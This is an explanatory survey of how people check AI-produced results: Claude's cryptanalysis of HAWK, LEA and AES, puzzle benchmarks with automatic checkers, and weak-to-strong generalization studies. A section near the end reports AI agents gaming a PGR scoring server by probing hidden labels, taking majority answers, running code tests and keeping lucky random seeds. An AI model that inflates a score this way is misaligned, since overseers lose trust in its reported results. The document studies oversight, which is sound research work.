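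### HAWK and LEA: attacks that anyone can run

HAWK is a signature scheme that NIST is considering for use once quantum computers can break today's signatures. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but nobody knew whether an attacker could find one until Claude did. The expected work to recover a key for HAWK-256, the small version, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a reduction of about 67 million times.

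Several copies of Claude worked on the problem together, and one dismissed the central idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it, so even the agents that produced the idea did not judge it reliably when it was half-finished. The finished attack was much easier to assess. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), calls verifying such attacks "extremely easy", because Anthropic can hand over the code and let others see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choice. The code runs in a few hours on a challenge that HAWK's own designers had published. The Anthropic researcher who supervised the work was trained in theoretical computer science and was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, but seeing that a recovered key worked did not require that expertise.

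The run checks only part of what Anthropic concluded about HAWK. The versions meant for real use have larger keys, and attacking those still takes far more computation than anyone can do. The claim that HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security relies on a mathematical analysis of how the computation grows with key size. The result on the small version supports that analysis but doesn't prove it. The exponent there fell from 64 to 38, a drop of somewhat less than half. People who doubt the analysis can still start from an attack that works.

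Claude also found an attack on LEA, a cipher for low-power devices. The full version of LEA scrambles data by repeating the same operation, called a round, 24 times, and Claude attacked a version with 13 rounds. The best previous attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ steps, which is far beyond any computer. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop machine. To test it, Anthropic's researchers choose a random key, encrypt messages with it and see whether the attack recovers the key.

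The key is a planted solution, but even someone who did not plant it can check a recovered key by encrypting a few of the messages with it and comparing the results. The tester should choose the key, or at least make sure that the attacker did not, because otherwise the program could simply contain it.

Each run tests only one key, and the researchers report that some LEA keys are harder to recover than others, so a successful run shows that the attack can work but not how often it does. An attack that failed on one key in ten would still recover 20 random keys in a row about 12% of the time. In July the team was still working out exactly how many messages the attack needs and how far it extends to 14 rounds. But they were much more confident in it than in their AES result, which they had found earlier and understood more completely.

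### An attack on AES that nobody can run

AES is the cipher that protects most encrypted data, from websites to hard drives. It has 10 rounds when used with a 128-bit key. Cryptographers have studied versions with fewer rounds for decades to estimate the full cipher's security margin. Claude's attack is on a 7-round version and poses no danger to AES in use.

The attacker must get the key holder to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion encryptions a second. Finding the key would then take about 2⁸⁹ more operations. Nobody will ever see this attack recover a key. This is normal in research on AES, where an attack counts as progress if it would need less work than the best earlier one, even if both are impossible in practice.

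Claude took about a week to find the attack. In its first runs, it reported that there was nothing to find because AES is the most-studied block cipher in existence. The researchers could not verify that report, since there is no short certificate that a better attack does not exist. They told Claude to keep looking for original ideas, and it found the attack after producing about a billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Like the HAWK attack, it cost about $100,000. Anthropic reports that two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

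The best earlier attacks look up values in a huge stored table of intermediate results, and at one stage they have to try 256 possibilities for something the attacker does not know. Claude designed a kind of fingerprint that is the same whichever possibility is right, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Reviewers first had to judge the argument and confirm that the fingerprint stays the same and that the rest of the attack still works with it. Claude had tested the idea with computations as well as mathematics, but testing one part cannot show that the whole attack would succeed.

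The researchers also had to judge how many steps the attack takes. Removing the guess cuts the work at that stage by a factor of 256, but the fingerprint takes more work to compute than the method it replaces. Claude found further savings to make up for this, and Anthropic puts the overall improvement at between 200 and 800 times, depending on how one measures the running time. Cryptographers usually measure it in encryptions, so they have to decide how many encryptions a table lookup or a fingerprint counts as. If the attack could be run, they could time it instead. Green is doubtful about how real the speedup is, since it exists only on paper and might shrink or disappear if somebody worked out all the details. He considers the result interesting but a small step beyond work from 2013.

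Checking the AES attack took a month partly because the two researchers who did it were not cryptographers. Anthropic's staff spent several hundred hours learning enough about the field to validate the claim and write the paper. A specialist would surely have been faster. The HAWK researcher was not a specialist in that problem either, and the two attacks cost about the same to find, but lack of expertise caused much more trouble with AES because the checkers had to understand the attack before they could believe it.

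Such checks could hold up research if models produce many claims like this one. At the rates in this case, one team of AI agents would produce about fifty results a year, and two researchers would check about a dozen. The researchers would get faster with experience, but probably not enough to close the gap. Anthropic expects that human reviewers may become the bottleneck in academic cryptography. Green already sees the problem in his own research, because models are better at producing results that look real than results that are real. A false claim about a runnable attack would waste a few hours of computer time, but a false claim like the one about AES could waste a month of researchers' time. A machine-checked proof can replace part of the work, though Green notes that an expert often still has to check that the theorem is stated correctly.

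### When a recovered key is a certificate

A recovered key can be checked directly, even if the solver's explanation of how it was found is wrong. Nobody can perform the 2⁸⁹ operations that would supposedly break 7-round AES, so that claim depends entirely on the argument for it, and a serious mistake in the argument may invalidate the whole result.

A mistake in the analysis matters more when the improvement is small. Claude also found attacks on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1 that improve on earlier ones by less than a factor of ten. If the analysis of one of these attacks undercounted the work by a factor of ten, the improvement would vanish. The LEA attack has far more room for error. It would still recover keys on a desktop computer if it needed ten times as many messages as estimated.

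Each added round generally makes a cipher harder to attack, so an experimenter can build a hardness ladder by varying the number of rounds. With few rounds, a test can plant a random key and check whether the solver finds it. With more rounds, even the best attacks become impossible to run, and scoring an improvement means judging an argument like the one about AES. In factoring, the scoring method doesn't change as the problems get harder. For some ciphers, including LEA, Claude has increased the number of rounds that researchers can attack in practice. It also found an attack they can run on 6 of the 32 rounds of the cipher Serpent, where the published work needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs of messages.

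Anthropic and academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin have built CryptanalysisBench, a benchmark that packages many ciphers so that others can measure how well language models attack them. A benchmark like this can score recovered keys automatically, but crediting a model for a result like the AES one would require a human reviewer or a machine-checkable proof.

### The secret weaknesses of December 2026

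The public has neither a certificate nor an argument for the most consequential of the recent findings. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI in which each company said that its own researchers had discovered flaws in the mathematics of cryptographic algorithms used to secure the internet. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. They did not disclose the affected algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

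Government agencies had already vouched for the discovery. On 2 December the NSA warned that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect cryptography in current use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels, and that Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

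The confirmation is good evidence that the weaknesses exist, since both agencies employ expert cryptographers and would be embarrassed by a false alarm. It is much weaker evidence of how serious they are. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that outsiders cannot tell whether the findings break any standard or only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind it. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the agencies saw a program recover a key or read an analysis and found it convincing.

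The public can sometimes check a result even when the method is secret. A company that could break a current standard could solve a public challenge and publish only the answer, as Eric Lu did with RSA-260, though this would reveal which standard was vulnerable. If the weaknesses only make an attack easier but still impractical, there is no answer to publish, and anyone without access to the analysis has to rely on the people who have read it.

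## Benchmarks of hard puzzles with cheap checkers

Benchmarks for language models tend to become too easy as models improve. Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 35% to 95% within three years, and scores on SWE-bench, which uses real software bugs, rose from 7% to nearly 65% in eight months. Fixed questions also end up in training data, so a model may have memorized the answers. To avoid both problems, *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) pairs a program that generates new puzzles at any chosen difficulty with a program that checks the answers.

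The NPPC benchmark covers 25 *NP-complete* problems. These are the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The 25 include packing items into a fixed number of bins, coloring the points of a network with three colors so that linked points differ, and planning a round trip through a list of cities within a distance limit.

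### A 3SAT puzzle from generator to checker

3SAT, one of the 25, asks for a way to set some true-or-false variables. Each clause of the puzzle lists three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The easiest level has five variables and five clauses. The generator guarantees that every puzzle has a solution, and the simplest way to do this is to plant one. Suppose it starts with A true, B false, C true, D true and E false. It then draws random clauses and keeps those that the planted solution satisfies:

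1. A or B or not C
2. not A or D or E
3. not B or not D or E
4. B or C or not E
5. not A or not C or not E

The solver is given only the clauses. Suppose a model answers that all five variables are false. The checker confirms that the answer has five values and then checks each clause. Every clause contains a "not", so they all hold, and the checker accepts the answer even though it differs from the planted one. Each clause rules out 4 of the 32 possible assignments, so five clauses rule out at most 20, leaving at least 12 correct answers.

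NPPC requires the assignment itself because a model could get a yes-or-no question right by luck. At the tenth and highest level, a puzzle has 80 variables and 80 clauses. The checker then reads at most 240 conditions instead of 15, while the number of possible assignments grows from 32 to about 10²⁴.

### Falling scores in early 2025

Yang and colleagues tested ten models on 12 of the problems, with 90 puzzles at each level. The models worked in text and could not run code. On 3SAT, GPT-4o solved 94% of the puzzles at level 1 and 1% at level 6. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91% at level 6, but 23% at level 9 and 13% at level 10. Across the 12 problems, most scores fell below 10% at the highest level. The clearest exception was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 74% of the hardest puzzles about finding a short string that contains a list of other strings. These results are out of date, since the models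 date from early 2025 or before.

Some of the failures had little to do with logic. QwQ-32B often reached its 7,500-token limit before giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes stopped partway through a long calculation and gave what its output described as an educated guess. The most expensive model, o3-mini, cost $522 to run on 10,800 puzzles, or about five cents each, while checking an answer cost practically nothing.

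NPPC's top 3SAT level is hard to do by hand but easy for a computer. A random clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments, so about (7/8)⁸⁰ of them, or one in 44,000, satisfy all 80 clauses. If NPPC's clauses are random apart from the planted solution, a program that guesses at random and checks each guess would usually finish within seconds. NPPC's levels have one clause per variable, well below the ratio of around 4.3 at which random 3SAT puzzles become very hard for computers.

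*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this criticism of two similar benchmarks, NLGraph and NPHardEval, pointing out that an *agent*, a model that can use tools, can solve such problems by writing code. The criticism also applies to NPPC's 3SAT levels. Yang and colleagues had already argued that tools do not remove the exponential worst case of an NP-complete problem. That is true as far as anyone knows, and the generator could produce harder puzzles, but worst-case hardness is little evidence of how hard the puzzles given to the models were. Those puzzles mostly tested how much careful bookkeeping a model could do in text. In *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 44 generated tasks, overall accuracy without tools fell by about 17% for GPT-5 and 44% for the smaller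 GPT-5-nano.

### "Scaling over oversight"

Yang and colleagues want a benchmark to keep up with AI progress in four ways. One is "scaling over oversight", which means that answers stay quick to check however hard the puzzles become. Despite the similar name, this differs from scalable oversight, which concerns tasks that are hard to evaluate. NPPC's designers left out problems without a fast check.

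At the highest level of NPPC's round-trip problem, the task is to find a tour of 40 cities with a total length of at most 300, and the checker adds up 40 distances. A delivery company would rather have the shortest tour, but nobody knows a short certificate that would always prove that a tour is the shortest. Yang and colleagues exclude such optimization problems for that reason. They also want the benchmark to cover useful real-world problems, such as delivery routing. These aims conflict, because the version of a problem that is easy to check may not be the one people need solved. A dispatcher must also use judgment to weigh late parcels against drivers' hours before anyone can set a distance limit.

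### Proving that two networks differ

The certificates described so far are single messages. In an *interactive proof*, the verifier can ask the prover questions, which lets it check claims that have no known short certificate. Shu and colleagues based their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, on this idea. The prover, traditionally called Merlin, has unlimited computing power but is not trusted. The verifier, Arthur, has limited computing time and can make random choices.

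Their simplest example concerns networks. Two networks are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. A renaming that works is a certificate, because anyone can confirm that it matches up all the links. It is harder to prove *graph non-isomorphism*, which means that no renaming works. A network with n points has n! possible renamings, and nobody knows a short certificate that covers every case. Arthur can check the claim as follows:

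1. He secretly picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin.
2. He renames its points at random and shows Merlin the result.
3. Merlin answers which network it came from.
4. Arthur compares the answer with his coin toss.

If the networks differ, Merlin can always answer correctly. If they are isomorphic, the renamed copy could have come from either, so Merlin can only guess and is right half the time. MERLIN-BENCH uses 24 copies at once, which gives a false claim a 1 in 2²⁴ chance of passing, or about one in 17 million. A person who can't taste the difference between two colas could use the same method to test a friend who claims to taste it.

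An interactive proof must be *complete*, meaning that a capable prover can get a true claim accepted, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted except with a small probability. That holds even when the prover is trying to cheat, and no human reviewer can offer a comparable guarantee. Soundness depends on Arthur's coin tosses staying secret, so the benchmark runs Arthur as a separate program and forbids the model to look at files outside its workspace.

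The two networks in the easiest pair both look like a ladder bent into a ring, but one has a half-twist like a Möbius strip. Both have the same odd number of rungs, between 701 and 1,001, and every point has three links, so counting links does not tell them apart. Two colors are enough to give linked points different colors in the twisted ladder, but not in the untwisted one. A short program can test all 24 copies for this. The harder pairs have up to 10,800 points and differ only in a deeply hidden parity.

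Other cases in the benchmark use the *sum-check protocol*, in which Merlin claims to know a sum with at least 2²⁸⁸ terms, one for each way of setting 288 or more true-or-false variables. Merlin states the total and submits a polynomial that should give the sum of the remaining terms for each value of the first variable. Arthur checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the total. He then picks a random number, and Merlin justifies the polynomial's value there in the same way, using the second variable. After the last variable, Arthur evaluates the original formula once, with his random numbers as the values of the variables. If the total is false, Merlin has to submit a false polynomial, which can agree with the true one at no more than five of the 2.3 × 10¹⁸ numbers that Arthur might pick. The lie therefore almost certainly carries over to the next round, and Arthur's final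 calculation exposes it.

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes. This class includes all of NP and is probably much larger. But a claim must still be stated in exact mathematical form before the verifier can start asking questions about it.

### Results on MERLIN-BENCH

The benchmark has 100 cases in three tiers. The third tier uses established verification tools. Lean checks mathematical proofs, Dafny checks that a program meets a written specification, and DRAT is a format for proofs that a logic puzzle has no solution. Ten models took the test as agents that could write and run code, with ten minutes and one attempt per case. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest total score. The table gives average scores over three runs for Sol and the related model Terra.

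| Tier | What the model must produce | Cases | Sol | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single certificate | 36 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| 2 | Correct replies in an interactive proof | 40 | 21.0 | 9.3 |
| 3 | A proof that passes Lean, Dafny or a DRAT checker | 24 | 16.0 | 12.3 |

Some of the certificates prove that an answer is the best possible, which NPPC's round trips cannot do. In one family of cases, the model must find the largest flow that a network of pipes can carry. It submits the flow with a cut, a set of pipes whose removal would separate the source from the destination. If the capacity of the cut equals the flow, no larger flow can exist.

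Most of the difficulty comes from hidden structure. An AI agent searched the literature for special forms of hard problems that have fast solutions, built cases around them, and scrambled the names and order of each case's parts. The structure works as a trapdoor, letting a solver who spots it finish in time. A case was kept only if Sol solved it within ten minutes when given the structure and a reference solution, and at least one weaker model failed without them. The scores therefore partly reflect this selection, and Sol's 62 out of 100 does not measure the share of hard problems it can solve.

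Shu and colleagues emphasize that models often failed to deliver a proof even when they had found the right approach. In the run they analyzed, Sol failed 16 of the interactive cases. It had the right method in eight of them, and in seven it made a practical error such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange. These groups can overlap. Terra, the weaker model, made practical errors in 18 of its 31 failures, but finding a method was the larger problem, since it lacked an adequate one in 24.

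An experiment with hints supports this reading. Without hints, Terra passed 9 of the 40 interactive cases. Practical advice, such as saving Arthur's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised this to 14. With a hint about the general approach, Terra found more of the right methods but failed to carry them out, and the score stayed at 9. With an explanation of how the puzzle had been constructed and what strategy to use, it passed 22. The benchmark therefore measures the ability to spot hidden structure and to turn a method into a proof that the verifier accepts.

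It also measures search by computer. On 18 of the certificate cases, removing the tools cut Sol's score from 12 to 2 and Terra's from 10 to 2. With tools, Sol solved all 18 easier problems with well-known fast algorithms, and Terra solved 17.

### What the 0.834 correlation compares

Shu and colleagues also report that models that did well on the abstract puzzles in the first two tiers tended to do well with the practical tools in the third. The rank correlation was 0.834, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. This is some evidence that skill on artificial puzzles carries over to useful work, but it comes from only 11 setups, two of which used the same model with different software around it. The top three also reversed order, from Sol, Claude 5 Opus and Claude 5 Sonnet on the abstract puzzles to Sonnet, Opus and Sol on the practical ones.

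This correlation could arise simply because some models are better at nearly everything. A second experiment tests transfer more directly. A model wrote a study guide based on attempts at the abstract puzzles, and a fresh copy read it before trying 48 practical cases. For comparison, another copy read a guide written without those attempts. Sol's score rose from 65% to 73%, although the results varied a lot between runs. Terra's rose from 36% to 43% with its own guide and to 51% with Sol's. The effects were smaller on two outside benchmarks, and in one case Sol's score fell slightly. These results are moderate evidence that experience with abstract proofs helps with practical ones.

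Every task in these comparisons has a formal verifier, so the comparisons show transfer from one kind of checkable work to another and provide no evidence about strategic advice or the interpretation of an experiment. NPPC offers slightly broader evidence, because its scores across nine models had a correlation of 0.82 with ratings on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. Models that were good at puzzles also tended to produce answers that people liked, but people can like a wrong answer, and general ability could again explain the link. None of these scores measures how well a person or a model can judge somebody else's work, because the checker, Arthur, is a fixed program and only the solver, Merlin, is tested.

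### The case for generated puzzles

These benchmarks have large advantages over ordinary exams for measuring what a solver can do. Experimenters can generate new puzzles whenever they need them. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each BeyondBench task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances, so a model is very unlikely to have seen a particular one in training. The model may have seen the method for solving them, which the researchers count as genuine learning.

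A good checker also removes *label noise*, mistakes in an answer key that cause correct answers to be marked wrong. BeyondBench uses a solver to find all the correct answers to a puzzle and accepts any of them. Listing every answer becomes impractical as puzzles grow, and BeyondBench's logic puzzles have at most eight variables. NPPC's checker needs no list, so it can handle puzzles with 80 or 8,000 variables. The wording of a problem can still introduce mistakes. NPPC's appendix defines 3SAT with "and" instead of "or" between the conditions in each clause. Under that definition, the first two clauses of the example above would contradict each other, because one requires A and the other requires not A.

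The puzzles can also be ones that nobody, including the experimenter, knows how to solve. Shu and colleagues propose a future version of MERLIN-BENCH in which a model tries to prove both a claim and its opposite, and earns credit if the verifier accepts exactly one, so nobody would need to know the answer in advance. They suggest Conway's 99-graph problem, which was still unsolved when they wrote. It asks whether a network of 99 points can exist in which every two linked points have exactly one common neighbor and every two unlinked points have exactly two. A drawing of such a network would be easy to check. Proving through their protocol that none exists could be impractical, because the prover would have to calculate values of enormous polynomials, which it might not be able to get from a short mathematical argument. A proof in Lean would probably be more realistic.

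Even MERLIN-BENCH needed some human judgment. Building the 100 cases took four to five days, including one or two days of human review. The verifiers had already accepted the reference solutions, so the reviewers concentrated on questions they had no checker for, namely whether the automatic tests were valid and whether the cases were meaningful and reasonable.

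## Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Puzzle benchmarks test a model after training. Experiments on easy-to-hard and weak-to-strong generalization also vary the training, by limiting it to easy examples or to labels from a weaker model.

The lesson for oversight depends on why the hard problems are hard. Some are hard to solve. Some are hard to label, so the people who write the training answers make mistakes. Others have answers that are hard to judge, so even an expert can't tell whether a proposed answer is good.

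### School questions as training for university questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, wanted to avoid the cost of labeling hard questions. They note that people who have or are studying for doctorates can get up to 40% of sufficiently specialized physics problems wrong. If a model could learn to answer university questions by training on school questions, nobody would have to write reliable training answers for the university ones.

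The study used seven measures of hardness: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer, the number of reasoning steps, and how poorly other language models did on the question. They correlated only weakly with each other, but models did worse on harder questions by every measure.

In the main experiment, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, saw eight or ten solved examples and then answered only hard questions. The examples were easy in some runs and hard in others, and for comparison the model also answered without any. The researchers then calculated the *supervision gap recovered*:

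SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

Each term is the accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy examples, on hard examples or on none. For instance, if accuracy is 50% without examples, 60% with hard ones and 58% with easy ones, the SGR is 8/10, or 80%. The measured SGR was usually between 70% and 100%. High-school examples worked as well as college ones for college questions in science and mathematics.

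Hase and colleagues think that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has from its earlier training on text, since ten high-school questions cannot teach it college chemistry. They think easy examples do this about as well as hard ones. In one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions than hard ones did.

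The effect weakened as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. On college questions, the SGR was 74% after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones. A model with a high SGR can still be unreliable. If it scores 30% without examples and 34% with either easy or hard ones, its SGR is 100%, but it still gets about two-thirds of the questions wrong.

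Hase and colleagues conclude that scalable oversight may be easier than people had thought. Their hard questions were hard to solve and to label, so the result supports training on easy questions when labels for hard ones are scarce. But every test question had a reliable answer, because the researchers needed one to score the model. They acknowledge that their findings may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, where people can rarely produce a reliable label, however much effort they spend.

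### Weaker transfer across ten levels of difficulty

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested the same idea with a finer scale and reached a less hopeful result. They measured difficulty with a method from educational testing that treats language models as the students. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty β for each question, so that the chance of a correct answer is

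P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. The researchers estimated ability and difficulty from leaderboard results for more than 4,300 models on each of six benchmarks. They sorted each benchmark's questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group and tested it on the other nine.

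Training on one group of questions mostly helped with groups of similar difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects, a model trained on the easiest group improved on neighboring groups but did poorly on the sixth group and harder ones. When the difficulty gap was large, training sometimes left a model less accurate than before. Training on hard questions did not reliably help with easy ones either. The pattern was similar in all seven models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters.

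Kordi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used only two or three levels of difficulty and relied on human judgments of what is hard. The number of reasoning steps in a solution correlated with difficulty for models at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 on another. A set of questions that people call hard may therefore contain many that are easy for models.

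The choice of difficulty measure is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement, since Hase and colleagues also tried a model-based measure and got similar results. The training also differed. Hase and colleagues mostly used a base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and left its parameters unchanged in their main experiment. Kordi and colleagues took models that already followed instructions and adjusted all their parameters in five passes through a small set of questions, about 117 for the benchmark ARC. If easy examples mainly draw out existing knowledge, these models had less to gain from them, and the extra training could do more damage. Finally, Hase and colleagues compared easy training with hard training, while Kordi and colleagues compared training on one group of questions with no further training at all.

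Human measures of difficulty matter more to an overseer, because the tasks that need another form of supervision are the ones people cannot label. Since human and model difficulty are only weakly linked, a model may do well on some tasks that people find hard, but it may also fail on tasks that look safe because people find them easy. It is therefore risky to treat difficulty as a single scale on which people can supervise everything up to a certain level.

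### Weak teachers and performance gap recovered

In the experiments so far, the training labels were correct but covered only some of the questions. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied labels that contain mistakes. Their team at OpenAI let a small language model stand in for human supervisors and a large one for a future AI that is more capable than people. The experiment had three steps:

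1. Train the small model on correct answers, then have it label new examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. Train the large model, the student, on those labels, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling.

The result is the *performance gap recovered*:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

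Suppose the small model gets 60% of the test questions right, the student gets 72% and the ceiling is 80%. The student has closed 12 points of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.6. A student that copied the small model's answers, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0.

The students almost always did better than their teachers, but the gain varied by task. On 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as common sense and ethics, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the gap recovered was about 25%. It rose to nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where these contradicted the teacher.

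In the chess puzzles, the student had to name the best move in a position. The performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size, but it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. Results improved when each model labeled puzzles for one slightly larger than itself.

The third task was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot responses a person will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, raised that figure by 10 to 20 percentage points.

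Transfer was worse on chess puzzles than on the language benchmarks, even though the best move in a puzzle is about as clear as an answer can be. These results therefore don't show that transfer works where answers are clear and fails where people must judge. Burns and colleagues leave open why the language tasks and reward modeling differ, but they point out that many of the language tasks may have appeared in some form in the student's original training data, which would make the right answers easier to draw out.

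Reward modeling is the closest task to the overseer's work, but its correct answers are defined by people's choices. A PGR of 1 would mean that the student predicts those choices as well as a model trained on them directly. If people systematically prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, a student that predicts their choices perfectly will also score the wrong answer higher.

In the experiment, larger students copied the mistakes of their teacher, a small model, less than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human mistakes, because a future model trained on a vast amount of human writing could be very good at predicting them.

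Later work has tried to improve the method. The research group EleutherAI tested several changes, and only a version of the confidence method showed possible signs of helping consistently. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a way to learn when to trust the weak teacher and calls the result near-lossless. Its chess test counts a move as correct if it matches the best move stored with the puzzle, and the paper reports each model's best accuracy over several settings. An overseer would not have the answers needed to pick the best setting.

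### AI agents that optimized the score

Because PGR is a single number, researchers can ask an AI to raise it. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this job to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent could propose methods, write code, train models and share findings with the others. The agents did not have the correct labels. They sent their predictions to a server, which returned a PGR.

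Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. With the accuracies in the example above, a PGR of 0.97 would mean an accuracy of 79.4%, just below the ceiling of 80%.

One of the simpler methods trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then continued more gently on all of them, and reached a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method, which favored students that were confident and gave the same verdict whichever of the two responses came first, reached 0.93. The researchers report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took far less time than proposing them would have. This is some evidence that evaluation can be easier than generation in research, though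 these methods came with a score and rested on ideas the researchers already knew.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, the most common answer was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the student to pick it.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs against tests to find out which ones worked.
- Agents recovered some hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose.
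- In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random starting points, kept the luckiest result and built on it.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patches to the environment led to new ones. Running a program against tests is a good way to find out whether it works, and the resulting labels were correct. Doing so broke the rules only because the experiment was supposed to show what a model can learn from a weak teacher. The server could easily grade the predictions but could not detect this violation, so people had to decide which entries to disqualify by judging whether each method answered the research question.

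The agents could submit as often as they liked, so their score on the chat data may partly reflect repeated selection on the test questions. Transfer to other data is a better test. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain was only half a point, which is within the range of chance. They tried only one idea, and they suspect that a better way of reading out the model's preferences might have helped.

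In a later study, Anthropic had agents train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each method's score was the fraction of the gap it closed between a model's starting result and a perfect one. The best method did better than ideas from experienced researchers, worked on a model 4.5 times as large and held up in a separate audit of longer conversations. The audit makes it less likely that the agents had merely exploited one benchmark. But the benchmarks and the audit don't directly measure how a model will behave once people rely on it.

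### Who held the answers

| Experiment | What was hard | Where the correct answers came from |
|---|---|---|
| Hase and colleagues | Questions that people find hard to solve or label | Answer keys |
| Kordi and colleagues | Questions that most models get wrong | Answer keys |
| Burns and colleagues, language tasks | Questions that a small model mislabels | Benchmark labels |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Positions in which a small model picks the wrong move | The puzzle collection |
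| Burns and colleagues, reward modeling | Predicting human preferences | The choices people made |
| Wen and colleagues | Finding a training method that works with a weak teacher | Hidden labels on a scoring server |

In all these cases the experimenters had an answer key, so they could measure how much transfer there was. Researchers disagree about how much to expect on tasks without one.

### From checkable tasks to looser questions

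*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) proposes using one AI system to test another's arguments. In a comment on the paper, Jacob Pfau, a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, wrote that experience with current models already gives strong reason to expect usable generalization from verifiable subjects to looser questions, such as which experiment to run next to test a debate method. He therefore thought the practical value of debate depended on how much it would take to make this generalization more reliable.

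In a February 2026 interview cited by Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly suggested that reinforcement learning on an ever wider range of mostly checkable tasks will also improve performance on tasks that are hard to supervise. Supporters of this view can point out that models already write well, although no fixed procedure can grade an essay. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing fairly reliably, so developers can train on their ratings. Training on similar tasks then explains good writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does.

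Their main argument concerns what they call a *training proxy*, an easier task used in place of the *true task* that people care about. For example, if the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest, a proxy could be to predict the results of existing honesty tests. Developers can score those predictions, and a model that predicts well may have learned a lot about why other models behave as they do. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty reliably, the model may have learned only how those tests turn out. To find out whether it can also design good experiments, somebody has to evaluate the experiments it designs, and the developers chose a proxy because they could not do that well.

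Pfau also co-wrote this paper, and the two positions are compatible, because a model's skill may carry over to looser questions even if nobody can show that it has. The disagreement is mainly about how much to rely on transfer that nobody has measured.

Everyday experience with models partly supports Pfau's view. Someone who asks a model which experiment to run next can run the one it suggests and see whether it was informative. But users will mostly notice only the bad advice they can recognize, so good experience with questions whose answers they can judge is weak evidence about the questions whose answers they can't.

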